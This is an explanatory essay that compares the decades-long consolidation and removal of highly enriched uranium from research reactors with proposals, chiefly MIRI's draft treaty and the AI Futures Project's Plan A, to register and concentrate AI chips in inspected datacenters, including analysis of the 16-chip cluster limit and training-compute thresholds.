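# Concentrating AI chips in monitored datacenters: what the consolidation of highly enriched uranium can teach

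## Why gather weapons-usable uranium in fewer places?

In nuclear security, consolidation means moving weapons-usable material from many sites to fewer, better protected ones. Since 1978 governments have done this with highly enriched uranium (HEU), mostly at civilian research reactors. They switch the reactors to fuel that is unsuited to weapons, ship the old fuel away and close sites. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would similarly bring the processors that train and run advanced AI into registered datacenters open to inspectors, and some cite the control of nuclear material as a model. How good a model it is depends on why consolidation made sense for uranium.

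### Enrichment and the 20% line

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Bombs and most reactors need uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7%. Enrichment raises that share. Ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapon designers prefer 90% or more. For policy purposes, uranium enriched to 20% or more is HEU, and anything below that is low-enriched uranium (LEU). The upper part of the LEU range, from roughly 5% to just under 20%, is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU).

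Higher enrichment reduces the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that can keep a chain reaction going. For a bare sphere enriched above 90%, the critical mass is about 50 kg, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). That is enough for a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Implosion designs, which squeeze the metal with explosives, need less. Plutonium gives off too many stray neutrons for the gun method to work (von Hippel, *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium*, 2004), so HEU is the material that makes the simplest bomb possible. South Africa's gun-type programme employed about 100 people in the early 1980s, and only about 20 of them built the devices.

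The critical mass of uranium falls smoothly as enrichment rises, with no abrupt change at 20%. The choice of 20% for research reactors was a trade-off, because less enriched fuel is harder to use in a weapon but produces more plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. According to the National Academies, a 40-megawatt reactor running on natural uranium makes about 8 kg of plutonium a year, enough for at least one weapon. A similar reactor running on weapon-grade uranium makes less than 100 grams but needs about 30 kg of fresh HEU a year. Somewhere around 20%, the fuel and the plutonium together are least useful for making a bomb.

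Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) think the 20% enrichment limit is too high. They calculate that uranium above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that somewhere between several hundred and 1,000 kg of 19.75% material could match or exceed the Hiroshima explosion. A 1,000 kg ball of uranium would be only 46 cm across. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, find the argument unconvincing and say that any limit must also take into account the harm a lower one would do to nuclear technology. The disagreement is mainly about future power reactors with tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium in their cores. Kemp and colleagues accept that the small quantities in a single research reactor would not have made a practical weapon, so the case for converting such reactors to LEU holds whichever side is right.

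Inspectors also need a figure for how much material is too much to lose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU, which is about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass.

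### How the uranium spread

HEU reached so many places because of a policy of sharing nuclear technology for peaceful research. President Eisenhower proposed the policy at the United Nations in December 1953, and it became known as Atoms for Peace. Von Hippel writes that the nuclear powers, chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union, exported research reactors to about 40 countries over little more than a decade. These small reactors make neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes.

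The first exported reactors ran on LEU, but scientists wanted more neutrons and longer-lasting fuel, and export rules loosened. From 1958 the United States also shipped HEU, and by the mid-1970s most of the exported reactors used it, usually at weapon grade. Between 1957 and 1992 the United States exported 26 tonnes of HEU for research reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that 17.5 tonnes of American HEU, or several hundred significant quantities, were still abroad in January 1993, in 51 countries. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had helped to supply. The shock helped bring about the American conversion programme of 1978, Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors.

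Military stocks of HEU were, and are, far larger than civilian stocks. The National Academies put civilian HEU in 2016 at slightly more than 60 tons and military HEU at 20 times that. But a thief needs only enough for one bomb, and civilian sites often had weaker security. Some research reactors stand on university campuses, and *Consolidation* (Bunn and Harrell, 2012) reported that some had no armed guards on site. Used fuel was also a theft risk. Fuel that goes into a reactor at 90% enrichment typically comes out still more than 80% enriched, and within a fairly short time it is no longer radioactive enough to disable a thief.

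Thefts did happen. In 1992 a worker at the Luch fuel plant outside Moscow stole weapon-grade uranium tens of times over several months, each time taking less than the plant's accounting system could reliably measure. He had 1.5 kg when police caught him during what von Hippel says was an unrelated investigation.

### Guarding it or getting rid of it

A government can keep such material from thieves in two broad ways. It can guard the material with fences, access controls, staff vetting and careful accounting. It can also eliminate the material by ending the use that requires it and downblending the HEU, which means diluting it with less enriched uranium until it is LEU. The National Academies call guarding "by definition impermanent and potentially imperfect" and prefer elimination because it is more effective once complete.

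Bunn and Harrell reason that better guarding lowers the chance of theft from a building but never brings it to zero, and that it has to be maintained every year through budget cuts and changes of government. Removing all the HEU from a building ends the need to guard it there. The National Academies acknowledge that a state with enrichment plants could enrich LEU again. A group without such plants could not, and guards at a research reactor mostly have to worry about theft by such groups.

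Consolidation sits between guarding and eliminating. The material still exists and still needs protection, but in fewer buildings. A simple sum shows the attraction. Suppose that each site has a 0.5% chance of suffering a theft in any given year, and that the sites are independent of one another. (The 0.5% is invented for illustration; nobody has a measured rate.) The chance of at least one theft somewhere among *n* sites is then

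1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*

If each site independently has a 0.5% chance of a theft each year, the yearly chance of at least one theft is about 39% with 100 sites and about 5% with 10. To reach the same 5% while keeping all 100 sites open, a government would have to cut the yearly chance at every site tenfold, to 0.05%.

Real sites differ in security, which affects which ones are worth closing. Suppose ten of the hundred sites are badly guarded, each with a 4% yearly chance of theft, and the other ninety are well guarded, each with a 0.1% chance. The yearly chance of at least one theft is still about 39%. Clearing the ten weak sites cuts it to about 9%, while clearing the ninety good ones cuts it only to about 34%. Bunn and Harrell therefore want the effort to go first to sites that combine weak security, a serious local threat and enough high-quality material for a bomb, taking some account of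 where owners are willing to give up the material.

The sum leaves out the size of a loss. If ten sites hold the stock of a hundred, each has ten times as much, and a successful thief could leave with more. Bunn and Harrell think this matters less than it seems, because a single terrorist bomb would already be a catastrophe. On their account, a store of 1,000 nuclear weapons poses nearly the same risk of theft as a store of ten. Their argument holds for a theft of enough material for one bomb, but it is less reassuring if the danger grows with the amount taken.

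Consolidation also has a mixed effect on the risk of insider theft. Closing a site removes a group of people with access, but the people at the remaining sites can now reach more of the stock, and fences don't stop those who work inside them. Bunn and Harrell report that almost all the known thefts of HEU and plutonium were of bulk material, such as powder, and went unnoticed until somebody seized the stolen material.

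Material has to be moved to reach a safer site, and a truck or train lacks the layers of protection that a fixed site can build up. Bunn and Harrell consider transport the stage most exposed to open armed attack. They accept the risk because the trip is brief and the benefit of emptying a site lasts, provided that both the shipment and the destination are well guarded.

### Consolidation inside a weapons state

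A country that keeps nuclear weapons will keep some HEU and plutonium, but it can choose how many places to guard. In *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008), the watchdog group POGO counted nine American laboratories and production facilities with weapons-grade material. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons complex, planned to consolidate its own holdings at five sites by 2012. Sandia National Laboratory was the first to give up its most sensitive material, in early 2008.

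Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was a harder case. POGO estimated that it held about one ton of plutonium and HEU, and seven million people lived within 50 miles. US rules sort such material into security categories, of which I and II require the heaviest protection. An October 2006 law set a goal of removing Category I and II material from the national security laboratories by March 2012. NNSA treated that date as an aspiration and committed to finishing by the end of September 2012.

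*Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Riley, 2013) is an insider's account of the work. The laboratory began with about 1,700 items, and staff had to process and stabilise almost every one before shipping it. Each receiving site had its own packaging rules. Most of the material went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Livermore's scientists still needed to experiment on larger quantities, so the laboratory trained staff to do that work in New Mexico, Nevada and Idaho. The de-inventory effort took five years, and NNSA announced its completion on 21 September 2012.

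The main motive for removing high-security nuclear material from Livermore was to cut security costs, according to Plaue (2012), *LLNL Activity Report for Week Ending September 21, 2012*, a memo by a federal safety board's representative at the laboratory. NNSA had expected to save about $30 million a year, and raised the figure to about $40 million when it announced that the removal was complete (*NNSA Completes Removal of High Security Special Nuclear Material from LLNL*, Los Alamos Daily Post). Part of the first year's saving went to retention bonuses, because guards who know that their jobs are ending tend to look for others, and the site needed full protection until the last shipment left. Livermore budgeted about $15.2 million for these bonuses, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012).

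The clearance did not settle the matter for good. In May 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it would increase the amount of fissile material in use at Livermore's Plutonium Facility. The proposal NNSA (2026) had assessed beforehand included raising the building from Category III back to Category II. Consolidation is easier to undo when the material is not eliminated, because somebody may want it back.

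The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is the centre of the American system for uranium. Its Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility opened in January 2010. The reinforced-concrete building measures roughly 300 by 475 feet, has a base fixed to bedrock, and had room for about 12,000 cans and a similar number of drums. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM 2010) reported that the facility would store the HEU then scattered around Y-12, and that NNSA expected to move most of it within 90 days.

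Early on 28 July 2012, eight weeks before Livermore finished, three protesters cut through three fences around this building, defaced it and beat on its wall with a hammer. Oak Ridge Today (2012) identified them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli. They never got inside, but they had reached the building at a site that was spending about $150 million that year on security and had a reputation as one of the safest in the country. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that a fixed camera covering the spot had been out of order for about six months. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and others heard the hammering and took it for maintenance. The first guard to drive up did not notice the intruders until they walked over to surrender.

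The causes predated that night. During construction, NNSA had dropped a planned barrier around the store, for budget reasons according to some officials. The guard contractor ended nightly interior patrols after being told in December 2011 to plan for less money. One company maintained the cameras and alarms, while another employed the guards. Official assessments had meanwhile rated the site highly.

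The 0.5% yearly chance of theft at each site, used in the earlier calculation, could change. If security at ten remaining sites decayed until each had a 5% yearly chance of theft, the overall risk would return to about 40%, slightly higher than with a hundred sites at 0.5%. Closing sites frees money for guarding the rest, but a government may be tempted to cut its total spending on security instead.

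### The terms on the AI side

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors that fill datacenters. Because chips differ in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100. They measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. The comparison with uranium therefore raises the question of whether gathering AI chips into fewer, monitored datacenters would reduce the danger as gathering highly enriched uranium did, since the chips are used to make a model that can then be kept elsewhere.

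## How were reactors converted, and what did it achieve?

The United States started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors (RERTR) programme in 1978 so that reactors could do the same work with LEU instead of HEU. The Department of Energy (DOE) still runs the conversion effort, which it moved into its Global Threat Reduction Initiative in 2004 and its Office of Material Management and Minimization in 2015. Since 1996 the department has also removed old fuel from other countries.

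### The steps of a conversion

DOE does not own most of the reactors, so a conversion starts with getting the host government and the operator to agree to consider it. Engineers then study whether the reactor can run on LEU, and if it can, the owners formally decide whether to convert. A detailed safety analysis, questions from the regulator and a licence follow, while a manufacturer makes the fuel. The National Academies estimate that the whole sequence generally takes less than nine years if a suitable fuel already exists.

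Often it did not exist, because LEU fuel has to hold far more uranium in the same space. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% contains 930 grams of uranium-235. To get the same 930 grams from uranium enriched to 19.75%, an operator needs

93 ÷ 19.75 ≈ 4.7 kg

Even that amount of LEU is too little, because most of the added weight is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons that the chain reaction needs. To allow for this and other losses, the National Academies multiply the amount by 1.2 to 2.0, depending on the reactor. Replacing each kilogram of HEU therefore takes 5.6 to 9.4 kg of LEU.

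The uranium has to be packed more densely because the core cannot simply grow to make room for more of it, as experiments and beamlines stand in fixed positions around it. Keeping the narrow coolant channels between the fuel plates the same width also keeps the existing safety calculations valid.

A typical fuel plate has a metal cladding around a filling of uranium-bearing particles spread through another material, such as aluminium. Manufacturers can't reliably pack particles into more than about 50 to 55% of the filling's volume, so fuel developers looked for compounds with more uranium in each particle. Uranium silicide proved dense enough for many medium-power reactors. For the most powerful reactors, which need even denser fuel, developers turned to alloys of uranium and molybdenum. The American design uses a solid foil of the alloy, known as monolithic fuel, instead of particles. Before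 anyone can use a new fuel, its developers have to irradiate samples and show that they keep their shape and hold in the radioactive products.

Loading the new fuel can take years, because some reactors replace only one or a few assemblies at a time. The Ford reactor at the University of Michigan, RERTR's first American demonstration, received its first LEU assembly in 1981 and took three years to convert fully. Its used HEU stayed at the university until October 1987, so the risk of theft hardly changed for almost six years.

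Removing old fuel can be much faster once governments want it gone. Research at Venezuela's RV-1 reactor ended in 1991, but its uranium stayed there for another 35 years. According to NNSA (2026), a team packed 13.5 kg into a cask less than six weeks after first visiting the site. The team escorted the cask 100 miles to a port, and a specialised British ship carried it to the United States. The shipment came a few months after the Trump administration ousted and arrested President Nicolás Maduro (Nuclear News, *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor*, 2026). Technicians at the Savannah River Site will process the uranium into HALEU.

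Some HEU cannot be removed this way. For Norway's remaining stock, DOE has developed a mobile plant that melts the material and blends it down on site. DOE plans to send the plant to Norway in fiscal year 2027, according to its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

### Why owners agreed

HEU worked well, so operators had little reason of their own to replace it. RERTR therefore promised them that a converted reactor would still serve its purpose. The LEU fuel had to last about as long as the old fuel, meet the safety criteria and cause no significant loss of performance or increase in cost.

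DOE also offers replacement LEU or other incentives to owners who give up their HEU. The United States gave owners another incentive by agreeing to take back used fuel it had supplied, including LEU, so they no longer had to store it. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union started lowering the enrichment of fuel for the reactors it supplied abroad, first to 36% and then to below 20%. Russia later worked with the United States and the IAEA to return the old fuel to Russia.

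Some governments set other conditions for converting. Chile would convert its reactor only if the new fuel was made in Chile, so its partners helped it build a fabrication plant and train the staff, and the conversion took ten years. Mexico did not want a bilateral deal with Washington, so the IAEA arranged an international one. Diplomacy was the difficult part of both conversions, which the National Academies describe as technically straightforward.

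American law added pressure to convert. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 allowed HEU exports for research reactors only if the reactor could not yet use LEU, the operator promised to switch when it could, and the United States was actively developing a suitable replacement fuel.

In 2005 Congress loosened the rule for producers of medical isotopes in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. These companies irradiate small pieces of uranium, called targets, inside a reactor. The exemption protected hospital supplies, but it also removed pressure on these businesses to stop using weapons-usable uranium. A 2012 law aimed to end exports of this uranium to isotope producers. DOE now counts all the major producers of molybdenum-99, the source of a widely used diagnostic isotope, among the facilities that have converted or shut down.

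The four Nuclear Security Summits, held between 2010 and 2016, gave world leaders an occasion to make commitments. They also brought offers to pay for new fuel or better facilities at individual reactors. The National Academies considered the summits an excellent way to win agreement on converting reactors and removing highly enriched uranium, and saw their end as a sign that American attention was fading.

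### What the totals measure

In December 2025 NNSA announced the 111th reactor converted or verified as shut down since 1978. It was the Kyoto University Critical Assembly in Japan, which is used for reactor physics experiments and training. One of its three cores had switched to ordinary silicide fuel in 2024. The other two needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel, which took American and Japanese researchers much of a decade to develop. A Korean institute turned the alloy into powder, and the French manufacturer Framatome pressed and clad it. The facility had stopped operating in 2021 and was still waiting for the regulator's permission to restart, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025).

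The figure of 111 is a weaker measure of the programme's effect than it seems, because RERTR's successor counted reactors that had shut down, which RERTR had not done. Between 2009 and 2014 DOE recorded 9 conversions and 17 shutdowns, and the National Academies found that very few shutdowns resulted from efforts to minimize HEU. Owners closed reactors because they were obsolete, lacked a mission or cost too much. Better computer codes had also made some reactor experiments unnecessary.

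A reactor also counts as converted once it receives a single LEU assembly, even if HEU remains in the core or in storage. Some reactors matter more than others, because a small number of them use most of the HEU that civilian reactors consume each year. The National Academies asked DOE to report separately on completed conversions, shutdowns and the amount of HEU still at reactor sites.

Progress has also slowed. From 2004 to 2014 the total grew by four to five facilities a year. It was 90 in 2015 and has grown by only about two a year since. Most of the reactors that could use existing fuels had already converted by 2009.

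The removal figures are stronger evidence of success because they measure the material itself. By the end of 2014, the United States had taken back 1,264 kg of HEU it had supplied, and 2,121 kg had gone back to Russia. A third effort had dealt with 1,825 kg of other HEU and plutonium. By 2020 the total was about 7 tonnes, and 33 countries and Taiwan had given up all their HEU. The latest total, which NNSA published in May 2026 after the Venezuelan shipment, is more than 7,350 kg. It includes plutonium, as well as material whose disposal NNSA confirmed but did not carry out.

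The amounts still moving are small. DOE's target for fiscal year 2027 is to remove 15 kg from partner countries or confirm its disposal.

### The reactors that held out

In 2009 DOE planned to convert the remaining 125 reactors on its list by 2018. By 2015 it was aiming to deal with 112 reactors by 2035. Part of the delay came from the list growing from 129 reactors to 200 as the programme took on more kinds of facility. The monolithic fuel had also failed irradiation tests and proved hard to manufacture, and the date for qualifying it slipped from 2011 to 2022.

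High-performance reactors, which produce the most intense neutron beams, account for much of the difficulty of converting reactors. In 2016, 74 civilian reactors worldwide still used HEU or planned to, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine that summarised the National Academies' findings. Eight were in the United States, and seven of those needed a fuel that did not yet exist. The eighth, owned by General Electric, could have used an existing fuel, but a legal dispute between the company and DOE held up talks on converting it.

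The National Academies suggested switching high-performance reactors in the United States and Europe to existing silicide fuel enriched to 45% or less as an interim step. Nearly all of them could probably run on it. The fuel would still be HEU, but it would be further from weapon grade than what they were using, and the reactors could switch without waiting for the new alloy.

The US government's own commitment to conversion then wavered. DOE's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) proposed to stop converting six American high-performance reactors and put NNSA's other national security work first. DOE requested $63.4 million for the budget line that includes conversion, but Congress provided $143.2 million. DOE now plans to spend the extra money on the high-performance reactor programme through fiscal year 2027.

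Europe is closer to results, though neither of its two leading conversions is finished. Belgium's BR2 reactor produces about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99. Its operators rearrange the core between 30-day cycles to suit different users, so the safety analysis had to cover many possible cores. More than a dozen specialists from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois supported the conversion, which has already taken a decade. By September 2026 the Belgian nuclear research centre had submitted the safety case to the regulator and hoped for approval in 2027 (Hale, 2026, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*).

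Germany's FRM II, near Munich, is further behind. It started operating in 2005, 27 years after RERTR began, and still runs on HEU. In November 2026 Framatome announced that it had made the first two full-size plates of monolithic fuel for the reactor. The plates contain depleted uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and serve only to test the manufacturing process. An irradiation test with HALEU is due in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026).

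In Russia the main obstacle is political. In 2016 the country had more than 40% of the world's remaining HEU-fuelled civilian research reactors. About half of these were very low-power assemblies, which can be a particular theft risk because their fuel is only lightly irradiated and a site may hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms. American and Russian scientists began studying six Russian reactors in 2012. They converted one, the Argus reactor in Moscow, and their work suggested that most of the others in the country could also use LEU without losing performance.

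Russian officials preferred to keep the HEU and guard it. The Soviet Union had earlier reasoned that civilian HEU posed no proliferation risk in a country that already had nuclear weapons. That reasoning is fair for the risk that a state might build a bomb, but it doesn't address theft. Joint work largely ended in 2014 as relations deteriorated. DOE stopped funding Russian conversions, and Russia no longer wanted American money for them. The National Academies concluded that outsiders had little influence left.

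The effort never covered military uranium. The world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the beginning of 2025, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), and a significant fraction was in weapons or available for them. NNSA's total of 7.35 tonnes, which includes some plutonium, equals about 0.6% of that stock. The US Navy also fuels its submarines and aircraft carriers with HEU, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

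Removing HEU from a poorly guarded university reactor is still beneficial despite the military exemption, but the exemption weakens the argument for asking other countries to give up their HEU, because the states that ask are keeping far more. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons but has kept a stock of the HEU from them despite American requests to give it up. Such requests would have been even harder to defend if the United States had stopped converting its own research reactors.

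### Is the replacement fuel safe to spread?

Converted reactors typically run on HALEU, uranium enriched to just under 20%. They need fairly small amounts, but developers of new power reactors want the same material by the tonne. DOE expects to have made more than seven tonnes available by the end of fiscal year 2027. In July 2026 it conditionally allocated some to NASA for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and some to the company Radiant for a small reactor for the US Air Force (World Nuclear News, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, 2026).

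In March 2026 Japan sent 1.7 tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) to the United States in a single shipment. Quantities that large worry Kemp and colleagues, who estimate that 1,000 kg or less would be enough for a bomb. If they are right, a country with enough HALEU could make a weapon without enriching the uranium further, and inspectors who rely on detecting that extra enrichment would lose their warning.

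Developers want HALEU because it allows smaller reactors that run longer between refuellings. Officials writing in NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) add that it reduces the world's dependence on weapon-grade uranium and plutonium. They have helped ten American companies build security and inspection arrangements into their designs. Cosgrove and Read are unconvinced by the weapons argument itself.

NNSA's claim about weapon-grade uranium is right for a research reactor that used to run on HEU, but it is weaker for a power reactor that could have used ordinary, less enriched fuel, because HALEU is closer to weapons use than that fuel. Still, lowering the enrichment limit for all reactors would bring back the problem that RERTR spent decades on, because at 12% enrichment a converted reactor would need to fit at least 1.6 times as much uranium in the same space. Stricter security for sites with hundreds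 of kilograms of HALEU would address the critics' main worry without affecting small research reactors.

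## What would concentrating AI chips require?

The main aim of the uranium effort was to keep weapons-usable material away from anyone who might build a bomb with it. Plans for controlling AI chips have at least three aims, and each requires a different amount of tracking, moving and inspecting.

### Three aims

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) chiefly want to deny advanced AI chips to terrorists and rogue states. They argue that governments should know where high-end chips are and stop smugglers from diverting them. They call this "compute security" and cite the control of fissile material as a model. It requires good records and enforcement, but not necessarily fewer sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had already raised the idea of limiting where states may keep AI chips.

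The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants chips gathered so that governments can verify a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written for MIRI, under which the United States and China would lead the halt, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Because the two countries would not trust each other to comply, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

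The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make AI research public and deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI datacenters if the deal collapsed. The group offers this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it the least bad plan it knows of.

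Plan A would control AI chips starting at the factory, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote small parts of the scenario. Few companies design AI chips and few plants can make them, so the two governments could order both to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Investigators would find existing chips using the size and power use of datacenters and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. Nearly all the chips would then go to licensed datacenters called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could visit.

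Chip factories, buyers and datacenters would all have to register with their government and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Datacenters would have to be very secure against cyberattack, and any that trained AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they had declared. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely. The post's guess is that all this would raise chip prices by a few percent.

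The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because the declared datacenters keep improving their models, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. The group calculates that a government training AI on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

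MIRI's plan leaves less room for error than Plan A. While open development was halted, a hidden project would keep gaining on everyone else. Missing a stock of chips too small to undermine Plan A might therefore defeat MIRI's agreement, which helps to explain why its rules cover such small clusters.

### MIRI's Article V

Article V of the draft, "Chip Consolidation", covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s if the chips share a site, have fast links between them or work together on one job. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in a building would stay within the limit, and a third would exceed it. A single eight-chip server of Nvidia's newer B200s would also exceed it, because each B200 does more than twice as much arithmetic as an H100.

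Each country would have 120 days to find every such cluster and bring it into a declared facility, a site the country has reported to the agreement's technical body and opened to inspectors. By the same deadline, it would submit a register giving the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. If a country kept its chips at too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to use fewer sites.

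Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken or surplus chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so an owner could not write chips off and quietly sell them. Under a separate article, inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation. Factories the inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

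Large datacenters would stay where they are, under private ownership, and accept monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger datacenter and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be too burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. For most of the world's computing capacity, consolidation would mean registration and inspection, whereas consolidating uranium meant taking it away.

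The 120-day deadline looks tight even so. MIRI's researchers expect governments to locate large datacenters within days or weeks, but they acknowledge that gathering the chips could take longer if the receiving sites had to build more capacity. They also describe a staged version in which countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. But this would give a cheating government longer to hide the smaller clusters.

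Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors have to determine whether they are running existing models or training new ones. The tools to do this remotely and reliably are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's survey, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting datacenters down until the tools were available. MIRI's draft allows for a shutdown, since inspectors can also check that chips are switched off. The draft treats gathering the chips as the only feasible option short of destroying them, at least until manufacturers can build chips secure enough to monitor remotely.

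Gathering chips also makes it harder for a country to break out of the agreement by building superintelligence before others can stop it. Other governments would know where the chips were and could disable them. The shorter version on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses "destroy" instead of "disable".

The precedents that MIRI cites for Article V come mostly from arms control:

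- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required inventories of large warships and notice of their replacement.
- The START I treaty of 1991 had the United States and the Soviet Union exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. It also kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites, so that inspectors would not confuse the two. MIRI likewise wants AI chips kept apart from other computers where possible.
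- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.
- The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

The article's list does not include the conversion of research reactors or the removal of their HEU. The IAEA example is the closest to chips in datacenters, but it is a precedent for inspecting material where it is, not for moving it to fewer places.

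### Why 16 chips?

MIRI chose the cluster limit by working out how long an undeclared cluster would take to complete a forbidden training run. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which MIRI calls realistic but optimistic, 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. The time they need to reach 10^22 FLOP is

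10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The same calculation for larger clusters gives:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (limit on further training of existing models) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (limit on new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
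| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |

MIRI's limit of 16 chips is low because its limit on training is low. A limit of 1,000 chips would still catch frontier developers, who need thousands, and it would spare universities and small companies and leave inspectors far fewer sites to visit. But 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 12 days, so MIRI cannot simply raise the chip limit. If the ban began at 10^26 FLOP instead, a cluster of 1,600 chips would need two years to reach it.

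The main dispute is therefore over the threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which is less than it took to train some models that are already public. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24. MIRI set the threshold low because nobody can reliably predict how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because better training methods will let developers do more with the same number of operations. Anyone who thinks today's models are safe enough to reproduce will find both 10^24 FLOP and 16 chips too low.

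MIRI also argues that the limit would affect few private individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is a fair point about hobbyists, but university departments and start-ups can own a few servers, so the limit could affect them.

Somebody could also split a large run among many small clusters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run so far has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. That is reassuring for Plan A, which is concerned with frontier models, but less so for MIRI. If a frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, 0.1% of it is 10^24 FLOP, the size that MIRI wants to ban.

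Sixteen chips may be too many to enforce one of the draft's own rules, the limit on further training of an existing model. An owner with 16 undeclared H100s could exceed that training limit in 73 days without any monitoring, starting from one of the many powerful models whose weights developers have released. Halving the chip limit to eight, which MIRI mentions as a possible revision, would only extend the time to 146 days. Scher and colleagues call the 16-chip limit "plausibly sufficient" only in combination with a ban on some AI research.

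### How hard are chips to find?

Smaller clusters are harder to find. MIRI thinks datacenters with 100,000 chips are easy to locate from their buildings and power use, and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. It considers the prospects unclear at 1,000 chips and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Two eight-chip H100 servers draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three electric cars charging at home, so they wouldn't stand out in satellite images or to power companies.

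Outside researchers can map some datacenters using public information. The research group Epoch AI finds them in satellite images and estimates their power from the number and size of their cooling fans. TechSpot reports that these estimates can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. Epoch estimated that its map covered about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025. The rest was not necessarily hidden, since Epoch was still adding sites and intelligence agencies have better sources.

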